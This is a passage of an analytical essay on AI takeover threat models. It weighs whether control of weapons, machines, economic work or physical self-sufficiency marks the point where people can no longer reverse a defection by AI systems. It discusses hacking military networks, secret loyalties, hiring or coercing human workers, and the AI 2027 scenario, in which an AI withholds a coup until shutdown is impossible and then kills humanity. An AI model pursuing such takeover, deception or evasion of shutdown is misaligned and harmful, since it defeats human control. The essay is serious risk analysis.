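Measuring AI's control of force might not help if AI can take the weapons it needs. In interviews in 2023, Shulman put computer intrusion early in a takeover and visible violence later. In that case, the official could see a reassuring figure for automated weapons on the same day that AI gained access to the army's networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the objection further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligent AI would find a way to gain physical power even if people had given it none.

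Under the first version of the objection, the official should also count weapons that an intruder could take over. An intruder can't take over a rifle that a soldier is holding, but it might take over a drone that a soldier flies by remote control. Suppose the example country has 300 remotely piloted vehicles with human operators besides its forty AI-run drones. Only the forty are under delegated control, but all 340 are open to seizure. Even if an intruder could only ground the 300, people would lose the use of them. Coercive capacity could still decide the outcome, but the official would need to count 340 vehicles instead of forty.

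Seizing force still depends on somebody having automated or networked it. Forethought describes four ways in which a person could use military AI to stage a coup. Three of them require the state's own army to have deployed autonomous systems widely: giving the systems a flawed chain of command, building secret loyalties into them, and hacking them. In 2025, Forethought judged that the systems armies had deployed were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. An army that kept most of its weapons in human hands would avoid much of this danger, though it would be at some disadvantage if its rivals didn't do the same.

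The fourth way is a rapid, secret build-up of new weapons, which needs no prior deployment by the army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones. The company had owned no weapons until that week. Forethought concludes that overseers should look at what a factory could produce, whatever its owners intend it for. By that standard, a plant that could switch from delivery drones to armed ones within days already counts towards coercive capacity. This leaves little distinction between physical control and coercive capacity, since the same machines can provide either, depending on their orders.

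How much of this an AI could do without human help depends on how capable it is. Davidson told AXRP that superintelligent AI might let someone stage a coup from a few automated factories, without putting AI into the official army, but only if one accepts the more science-fictional claims about its abilities, and he called the question unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such claims. If they are right, no limit on AI's share of the work, machines or weapons would keep people safe for long, and the threshold would be a level of ability. Shares matter most for AI of roughly human ability, because it has to use existing machines and weapons or build new ones openly enough for people to notice.

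Shulman's ordering also brings the argument back to Christiano. If intrusion comes before violence, the decisive event may happen without any weapon moving. But breaking into an army's network doesn't by itself defeat the army. People who discover the intrusion in time can disconnect the equipment and fall back on radios and paper orders, if they have kept some equipment that works without the network. The intrusion becomes decisive when they have no such fallback or discover the intrusion too late to use one.

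### What people could do with their own force

States have enormous destructive power, which might suggest that people would win any confrontation in which they kept control of it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what some of that power could achieve. He assumed that an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looked for measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice, and considered three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global shutdown of the internet, and special-purpose AI that would fight the rogue one.

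The pulses would damage electronics on the ground, but each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and the only real test would be to set off such an explosion. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing centres may be better protected than most buildings.

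A pulse could harm people more than the AI. It would probably seriously damage the electricity grid, which people would need to keep fighting, while the AI might survive in shielded machines or restore itself from backups. The pulse would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thought it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and concluded that the pulses may not be a viable option.

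An internet shutdown would be less violent but also very hard to carry out. The internet has no central switch, and the companies that carry most of its traffic are spread over many countries. The physical network includes more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables and many private links. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to stop, because nine of its twelve main operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries. But stored copies would keep much of it running for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, without the internet to organise the work.

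Vermeer gives the third option, using other programs against the rogue AI, somewhat better odds, though he calls it highly speculative. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. People could run the hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on computers it could break into. But a program free enough to beat the rogue AI may also be too free for people to control. In a joint defection, people would also have to find a capable AI that hadn't defected.

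These findings suggest that counting weapons is as unreliable a measure of people's force as it is of AI's. A government could command every warhead it owned and still have no good way to use them against software running in thousands of buildings, many of them in other countries. Its usable force would be much smaller: troops who can enter a data centre and engineers who can cut its power, with the agreement of whoever governs the territory. Vermeer deliberately left such local measures out of his study, so his pessimism doesn't extend to them. Where people can identify specific targets, he expects less destructive measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, to be better. He also thinks countries that had planned together in advance could respond in ways none could manage alone.

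Even identifying the targets may be difficult. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape how other countries responded. A government that suspected a rival state might aim its forces at that state, and one that wasn't sure might not use them at all. Either way, AI would gain time without defeating anyone.

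Time helps the AI only if it can keep itself running. Vermeer supposes that an AI as threatening as the one in his study might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. In that case, people would have to find and destroy it, with the difficulties he describes. But if the AI couldn't replace its own failed parts, people might win by guarding the spare parts and waiting, even if the AI had more weapons.

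## Arguments that physical self-sufficiency sets the threshold

If physical self-sufficiency sets the threshold, people can reverse a defection until AI and its machines can keep themselves going. AI that relies on people to repair power stations and data-centre cooling pumps, mine raw materials and make chips can't outlast people who refuse to help, even if it has won every battle or does 90% of a country's office work.

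Suppose the defecting systems in the country of twenty million hold the data centres and guard them with the patrol drones. The country makes no chips, imports the parts for its cranes, and relies on human crews to maintain its power stations. The servers run until something breaks that only those crews can fix, which could happen that afternoon or in two years. Meanwhile, people have to live without the work AI did. If the systems have spare parts for eighteen months and the cities have food for three months, the systems' dependence on people won't help. The argument therefore works only where people can hold out for longer than the machines.

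### What AI would have to run

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines self-sufficiency with a thought experiment in which every human drops dead and the AI systems go on copying themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, power supplies and robots they have. Just to keep running, they would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, they might at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

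AIs wouldn't be self-sufficient just because they knew how to do the necessary physical work. An AI might understand every repair in a power station but have no robots there because the owners had kept human crews. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that the definition of self-sufficiency should depend on deployment. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, since it is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. If she is wrong about that, people could protect themselves by keeping a few essential jobs.

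People could reverse a defection by refusing to work if AI still needed them for even one essential step of production. Suppose that making and powering a chip takes 200 steps and AI can do 198 of them alone. AI runs 99% of the chain, but it can't make and power new chips if people refuse to do the other two steps. How soon the refusal would take effect depends on which two steps they are. The servers might stop within days if nobody ran the power stations, but without people to run the chip factories, they would keep going until the existing chips wore out. The percentage of machines that AI controls doesn't measure whether people could stop the chain or how soon the servers would fail.

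The thought experiment also removes all the people, who after a defection would still be there, cutting cables and blocking roads. AIs that could barely survive on an empty planet might not survive that resistance. But AIs could also put people to work. Cotra concedes that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

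### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He puts the chance of it happening in the next twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20%. Their reasons matter more here than their dates, because the reasons concern what people can do that machines can't.

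One reason, Lee says, is that robots have poor hands. They can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, whereas a human hand is full of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't train robots on what a hand feels because they don't yet have the sensors to record it. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars add lasers and radar to their cameras. Lee allowed that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

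Lee is more worried about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Six years before the debate, he looked at Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects that maintenance takes too much human labour for such a low-margin business.

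Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate if robot production were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows predictable curves once it gets going, but said that repair might not. Repair matters because the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output annually, they would build about 5 million in the tenth year, for a total of about 10 million. Most of those would be at work if robots lasted for many years, but only about 100,000 would be working at any one time if each lasted a week. Lee thinks that even after somebody builds a robot as good as a human body, producing the 100 million or billion he has in mind would take another ten to twenty years.

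Lee's examples are about businesses, which have to make a profit. AIs fighting for survival could run robots at a loss, as armies do with much of their equipment. But the robots they started with would mostly be ones that companies had found worth building, so high repair costs would limit how many there were, even if the AIs stopped caring about cost once they defected.

The last disagreement is over tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would pay. Lee questioned how much it would pay,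 since he assumed that factories had already automated most of their routine tasks. She answered that chipmakers can't expand fast enough to meet the demand from AI companies, so anything that helped them build factories would be valuable. She also thinks AI may become able to learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error, even if it does the job badly at first. AIs cut off from human experts could learn this way only if their existing chips lasted long enough, so they would fail if relearning took ten years and the chips lasted five.

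Cotra doesn't assume AI would need humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution like this, but that it could take decades. If it came quickly, an official counting robots and automated power stations would get no warning.

### How many people AI would still need

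Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. She asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces. The AI would supply the expertise, and nobody would have to build a better robot hand first. Lee hoped people wouldn't put up with this, but he agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way if enough people were willing, and that it might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably.

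Lee didn't accept Cotra's figure of a thousand people. Cotra explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs left over, like the workers in a nearly automatic factory who pick things up and put them down. Lee first estimated that the AI would need tens of millions of people, though he later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that the leftover jobs are scattered. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the machines can't, and others have to climb telephone poles and wriggle through crawl spaces to connect cables. He added that if a thousand people were enough, the AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

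Scattered jobs add up quickly, though not necessarily to tens of millions. Suppose the AI needed 20,000 mines, factories and substations, each with five people on each of three shifts. That would take 300,000 workers, even with almost everything automated. More people or robots would have to provide those workers with food, housing and medical care. But Lee was picturing everything a modern civilization makes, and AIs could survive without most of it. Nobody knows how much they could drop because, as Collier pointed out, the chips and energy that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

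Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain that sustains the AIs, work out how many people could die without affecting them, and track the number still needed as it falls. Once that number reached the thousands or hundreds, a small group of people who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides might be enough for a takeover.

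The official with only one figure might learn more from the number of human workers the AIs would need than from AI's share of the machines. AIs that needed ten million workers would have to feed and govern half as many people as live in the example country, and stop them from walking out, whereas AIs that needed a thousand could pay them very well or put them under guard. But the official would also need to know how skilled the workers must be. If the AIs depended on 5,000 engineers whom nobody could replace, those engineers could stop them by leaving. The same walkout would achieve little if any adult could do the work by following instructions through an earpiece, because the AIs could recruit 5,000 others. Better instructions could therefore weaken people's position even if the number of robots stayed the same.

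### Adequacy, parity and supremacy in making AI

Cotra's milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy describe how this dependence could fade. Suppose a chip factory makes 100 chips a day with both people and AI. It reaches adequacy when it can make even one chip a day without the people. It has passed parity if it would make 40 without the people but only 30 without the AI, and supremacy if it would make 105 without the people. Chess has already passed supremacy, since computers playing alone win more games for the same money than computers with human partners.

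On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the tests to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production covers the chips, factories, factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects AI to reach the research milestones first, and thinks that AI with supremacy in research could probably learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than today's systems need. After that, production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

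Adequacy in production is a little short of self-sufficiency. If the factory made one chip a day by itself while twenty wore out, the AI population would still shrink, only more slowly. Adequacy is also easy to miss. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely manage it, and a factory owner would be just as unlikely to send all the workers home as a test. People might therefore keep believing that AI needed them for some time after it no longer did.

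Parity is easier to misread, because people who could make only 30 chips a day without AI might still be all right. They don't need chips to stay alive, as AIs do. Reversal depends more on whether each side can meet its own needs than on which side would lose more output.

Cotra argues that producing AI takes so many physical and scientific skills that AI which did it better without people would also do better without them at any physical task with a measurable result, including blowing things up. By then, she argues, every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to. If she is right, AI would control the work, the machines and the weapons together, so the choice of measure would hardly matter.

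Even if AIs were better at fighting, a government could insist on human soldiers. That policy would be hard to maintain against rivals without it, however, and AIs that ran all the mines and factories could make their own weapons. The claim is fairly convincing about the final stage, but it leaves open what happens earlier, when the measures can still diverge. For example, an army might automate its drones while people still did all the mining.

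### What extinction would require

The argument from self-sufficiency is strongest when the AI's goal is to kill everyone. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied that possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They found no way for AI to kill everyone with the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, but they couldn't rule out extinction in the other two scenarios.

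The RAND study concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without people because killing nearly everyone isn't enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The AI would have to find the survivors after the people who ran its power stations had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that, in such a collapse, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

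The four requirements don't include AI's share of the economy's work, which seems to favour physical control as the measure. But Vermeer's team deliberately excluded anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society. If the 800,000 survivors came out of hiding and the AI had been switched off, the species would have survived, but they would have little left to regain control of. People could lose any realistic chance of reversing a defection while the risk of extinction, as RAND defined it, was still low.

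In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, these two events happen well apart. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior American officials in late 2027. The next year, workers who have lost their jobs to AI take well-paid jobs building factories in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. This resembles Cotra's arrangement with the earpieces, except that these workers are glad to have the jobs. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

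By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the rest. According to the scenario's summary, the AI acts once enough robots exist. If monthly output had doubled every year from the end of 2028, the factories would have built about 30 million more robots by mid-2030, comparable to the tens of millions of people that Cotra thinks AI needs today. The scenario projects faster growth than that while the robot economy can trade with the human one. But the total isn't the minimum the AI would need, because it waits unusually long to be nearly certain of winning.

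People in the story lose control much earlier. The scenario gives December 2027, before the great robot build-up, as probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of deciding their own future. Agent-5 considers a coup at that point but holds back because people could probably still shut it down. For the next two and a half years, its power depends largely on people's trust. Although the scenario is not evidence that events would go this way, it describes a coherent case in which the number of robots determines when people die but not when they could last have changed course.

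### Borrowed machines and hired people

An AI might not have to build robots if it could use what already exists. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. He says the best argument that this country couldn't take over the world is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

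RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In a RAND exercise, an AI controlled water and power systems as well as robots and drones.

Borrowed machines would help an AI more in winning a conflict than in surviving after it. Self-driving cars could block every road to a data centre, but they couldn't replace its worn-out cooling pumps, and they would soon need mechanics themselves. Controlling a city's water would let an AI threaten the city, but the waterworks would still need servicing. An AI without capable robots would need people to do this maintenance.

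The Existential Risk Observatory suggested in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and pay people to do whatever it needed. It criticised RAND for assuming that spreading a disease would require capable robots, when people could be paid or persuaded to do the work. RAND's study did allow for human help in the early stages, as The Sociable reports. But people can't replace robots at the end of an extinction plan, because they would be among its victims.

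The AI could also hire people more easily before an open defection than after it. A contractor who gets an ordinary order from a normal-looking firm has no reason to refuse. Once everybody knows that the AI has rebelled, a technician may well ask who is paying, and stolen money is useful only while shops accept it. The AI could still deceive some people into thinking they worked for a human employer. It could also force people to work, using armed drones over the power station and cameras on the engineers' heads to catch sabotage. In that case, it could tolerate depending on people physically only because it could coerce them.

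The Observatory's main objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, about one in 8,000. That ratio leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could have killed many more, so it doesn't show that a small attack by an AI would be enough. The surrender fits the argument for force better than any argument about robots. But the Germans then held the country for years while relying on Dutch farmers and railway workers, and no human ruler has ever been self-sufficient. An AI could likewise rule millions of people while depending on their labour.

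People would keep some power over an AI in control for as long as it needed their work. A commenter on the Observatory's article argued in a reply that such an AI would have no reason to hurry, since it could carry out its plans at any later time. It could spend the first years having people build the robots, power stations and chip factories that would eventually replace them. Each new factory would make their refusal to work less of a threat, so how long they had to reverse the defection would depend partly on how fast they built.

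## Economic and bargaining models of withdrawing AI work

People who refuse to repair the machines also lose the work the machines were doing. Economists who have studied sudden losses of oil and gas have found that an input's share of spending can be a very poor guide to how much output falls without it. In a simple version of their models, a country whose firms spend 10% of its output on AI could lose anywhere from about 9% to about 90% of its output if it lost nine-tenths of its AI work, depending on how well it could manage with less of that work.

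### From small losses to large ones

Most of this research starts from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When one part of an economy becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by the percentage loss in productivity multiplied by that part's sales as a share of GDP. For an input such as labour or AI, the relevant share is its cost share, the fraction of total costs that firms spend on it. If AI's cost share is 10% and 1% of its work disappears, output falls by about 0.1%.

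The theorem holds in efficient markets, where firms keep buying an input until one more unit is worth only what it costs. A firm that pays $50 for an hour of AI programming therefore loses about $50 of value if it has to do without that hour. The loss barely depends on how easily the firm could find a substitute or how complicated its supply chain is.

But this is only true of the first few hours. Firms give up their least useful work first, so by the time 90% of the hours have gone, each further hour they lose is worth far more than $50. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks. They compare Walmart with American electricity production, which each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP. Hulten's theorem predicts the same damage if either shrinks, but a large loss of electricity would clearly be worse. Baqaee's later essay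 in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) explains that the difference shows up in their shares of GDP. Walmart's share would fall if it were in trouble, because shoppers would go elsewhere, but electricity's share would rise sharply if power stations were in trouble, because buyers would compete for the remaining supply. A rising share is a sign that each further loss will do more damage than the last.

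In the 1970s, oil producers held back supply. The price rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $31 after 1979, and spending on crude oil went from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that supply fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying 13% by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Multiplying it by the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, more than two and a half times as much. They accept that people could quibble with the 13%, but a different figure would change both results in the same proportion. Both results leave out any knock-on fall in employment or investment, so the full loss was probably greater.

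The better estimate uses oil's share after the shock, which nobody could have known in 1972. Similarly, an official who knew AI's share the day before a defection would not know what it would be afterward.

The damage also depends on whether a country loses one AI supplier or all of them. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms in the same sector can usually replace one another, while different sectors mostly can't. If one developer's systems failed, its customers could switch to a rival, as Walmart's shoppers could. A joint defection would remove the rivals too, which makes it more like losing electricity. An outage at a single AI company is therefore a poor guide to the damage a joint defection would do.

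### A worked example

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution for how easily one input can take the place of another. If a 1% rise in an input's relative price leads firms to cut their relative use of it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. If they cut it by only half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. With that number, a standard formula gives the output left after a country loses some of its AI work:

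Y = (s·x^r + 1 − s)^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

Y is output as a fraction of its level before the withdrawal, s is AI's cost share and e is the elasticity. x is the fraction of AI's work that people can replace with rehired clerks, simpler software or AI that still obeys.

Suppose AI has a cost share of 10% and people can replace a tenth of its work, so that s and x are both 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and x^r is 10. Output is then 1/(0.1 × 10 + 0.9), or 0.53, which is a fall of 47%. Other elasticities give very different results:

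| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 82% |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as the elasticity approaches 1 is Y = x^s. An input's share never changes in this case, so Hulten's rule also works for large shocks if one applies it as a series of small ones. Each 1% cut in AI's work lowers output by about 0.1%. After 229 such cuts, a tenth of the work is left and output is down by 21%. Baqaee and Farhi note that economists often build their models on this case, partly because the mathematics is convenient. Such a model would miss most of the damage in the bottom two rows.

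If nothing else differs, a country with a larger AI cost share loses more output when AI work is withdrawn. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with people able to replace 30% of AI's work, a country with an AI cost share of 60% loses 58% of its output, while a country with a share of 10% loses 19%. But a difference in elasticity can cancel this out. If the elasticity is 2 in the first country and 0.2 in the second, the first loses 47% and the second loses 48%.

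AI's cost share can fall while people become more dependent on it, so spending on AI can be a misleading measure of how safe a country is. Baqaee and Farhi describe how sectors whose productivity grows quickly tend to get cheaper and shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose that AI has a cost share of 50%, the elasticity is 0.5 and people could replace a tenth of its work. Losing AI would cut output by 82%. If AI then becomes ten times as productive, its cost share drops to 9% because its work is so much cheaper. But people can now replace only a hundredth of that work, and losing it would cut output by 90%.

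All these figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the right elasticity for AI work as a whole. The formula values everything at market prices, so it understates the loss of cheap necessities such as water. It also leaves out how long the loss lasts. A 47% fall in output that lasted a week would reduce the year's output by less than 1%, but people can't go a week without water. The formula doesn't include food stores either, which wouldn't change any number in the table but would give people longer to adapt.

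### Germany without Russian gas

The loss of Russian gas tested this kind of model in public. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* (2022) what Germany would lose without Russian gas, which had made up about 55% of its gas supply. They assumed that other suppliers could replace a little of this and that power stations could burn coal instead, leaving a shortfall of 30% for homes and businesses.

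Their detailed model of supply chains gave a loss of 0.2–0.3% of national spending. They didn't want to rely on that, so they also used a simpler model with an elasticity of 0.1, deliberately lower than published estimates for industry and households. It gave a loss of 2.2% of GDP. Their overall forecast was a fall in GDP of 0.5% to 3%, compared with 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020.

Many people thought this was dangerously optimistic. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The chief executive of BASF, the chemical company, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. The critics feared that less gas would mean less glass, less glass would mean fewer bottles, and fewer bottles would leave hospitals short of medicine. If nothing in the chain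 had a substitute, a 20% cut in gas would mean a 20% cut in everything that followed.

Russia began reducing gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. According to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), Germany bought more gas from other countries and, between July 2022 and March 2023, used about 20% less than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly. GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

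Moll and colleagues think German firms adapted better than their managers had expected because the managers were thinking about individual factories. A chemical plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can import ammonia. It also helped that firms had time to make changes that are impossible overnight. One German firm, for example, switched a glass furnace from gas to oil.

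Moll and Schularick had helped to write the 2022 forecast, so they were assessing their own work. Both sides had also measured the loss against a Germany that kept Russian gas, which nobody can observe. But the economy barely grew over the period, and Moll and colleagues point out that a 12% loss would therefore imply growth of about 12% with Russian gas, which is absurd. The outcome is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions but weaker evidence for the exact forecast, because Germany had to cut its gas use by 20%, not the 30% the forecast had assumed.

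In the gas case, even a little substitution greatly reduced the loss of output, but this depends on the cut being fairly small. Moll and colleagues illustrate the effect of substitution with the formula from the worked example and a cost share for gas of 1%. A 20% cut in gas lowers output by 20% with no substitution, but by only 2.7% at an elasticity of 0.05. With the same share and elasticity, the formula gives a 36% fall in output if half the gas disappears and an 87% fall if nine-tenths of it does. A joint defection could remove most of a country's AI work in an afternoon, so it might be much more like the nine-tenths cut.

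Germany also had help that people might lack after a defection. It could buy gas and ammonia abroad, while a worldwide defection would leave no unaffected country to import from. It had also filled its gas stores during the summer, partly with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany would have got through the winter even if Russia had stopped deliveries in March, but would have ended it with its stores about 25% full instead of 65%.

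Prices did much of the rationing. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecasters had been right but thought good policy was a key reason. Models like theirs assume that prices still reflect scarcity and that people still gain by responding to them. In the country of twenty million, the defecting AI ran payroll and insurance. If its defection stopped wages and payments, a higher bread price would do little to get bread to the people who needed it, because many of them would have no money to spend.

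The episode also bears on whether leaders are willing to act. The German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared an economic collapse, and many people thought it softened its support for Ukraine for the same reason. Moll and colleagues conclude that it probably overestimated its dependence. A government that believed shutting down AI would cost 12% of GDP might likewise delay the shutdown even if the true figure were 2%, and the expected loss would then protect the systems as well as a real one.

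### A threshold for wages

Some economic models of automation have a sharp threshold at which pay changes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which it suggests measuring by how much computing power a machine would need. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

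At first, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive. Once the share of tasks that machines can do passes a threshold, wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work, even though some tasks still need people. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a country's machines can do three times as much work as its people. While machines can do less than 75% of the tasks, there are too few people for the rest, and employers pay well for them. Above 75%, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some have to compete with machines, which lowers everyone's pay.

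At 80% automation, wages in this country have collapsed. But if all the people stopped working, a fifth of the tasks would go undone and output would fall to zero. If the machines stopped instead, people could spread themselves over all the tasks and output would fall by 75%. By Cotra's removal test, the machines reach parity only when they can do every task. Wages are misleading because they reflect what employers would lose if one worker left, which can be very little even when losing all the workers would be a disaster.

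In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once firms have built enough machines for workers to become scarce. In the invented country, tripling the number of machines would move the threshold from 75% to 90%, so wages at 80% automation would go back up. But losing the machines would then cut output by between 80% and 90%. People would be better paid but more dependent on machines, so neither a fall in wages nor a recovery shows whether they could reverse a defection.

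People would probably be worse off in reality than in the model, which assumes that they never forget how to do the tasks they have handed over. Korinek and Suh also consider societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. A country that wanted to stay able to manage without AI would need to reserve different jobs, such as running the waterworks and repairing the grid.

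### When either side would rather fight

Unlike gas, defecting AI systems might negotiate, for example by offering to keep supplying power and medicine if people leave them alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this kind of conflict. He considers AI systems that have goals at odds with people's, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out much stronger systems, which would lose so little by fighting people that they would have no reason to bargain.

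In the model, two sides want the same resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. Suppose the resources are worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, half of the remaining 80, so both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than 40. In general, if the AI side has a chance p of winning and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. Those add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole, so some peaceful split is better for both. This is consistent with the fact that most conflicts don't end in war.

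AI's share of the work affects d, the destruction caused by fighting, because a country that relies more on AI loses more when fighting stops that work. If d rises from 20 to 60, fighting is worth only 20 to each side, and people would accept any arrangement that left them more than that. Dependence therefore makes war less attractive, but it also means that AI could take more before people would choose to fight. The AI side would also settle for anything above 20, so people could take more before it would fight. Goldstein's version assumes that both sides suffer from the same destruction. If people lost their food deliveries while the AIs lost only some spare servers, most of the pressure to settle would fall on people.

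One of Goldstein's proposals for avoiding war is to increase trade between people and AIs, for example by giving AIs property and contract rights. Trading partners have more to lose from fighting. But more trade would also make people more dependent on AIs, so they would have to give up more to take back control later. Goldstein also suggests that AIs might begin acting together by going on strike at the companies that use them. A strike would let AIs use their share of the work to win concessions without weapons.

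Goldstein defines power in this model as the chance of winning, p. Work, machines and weapons could all affect p, but the model doesn't derive p from any of them, so anyone using the model has to supply a value for p.

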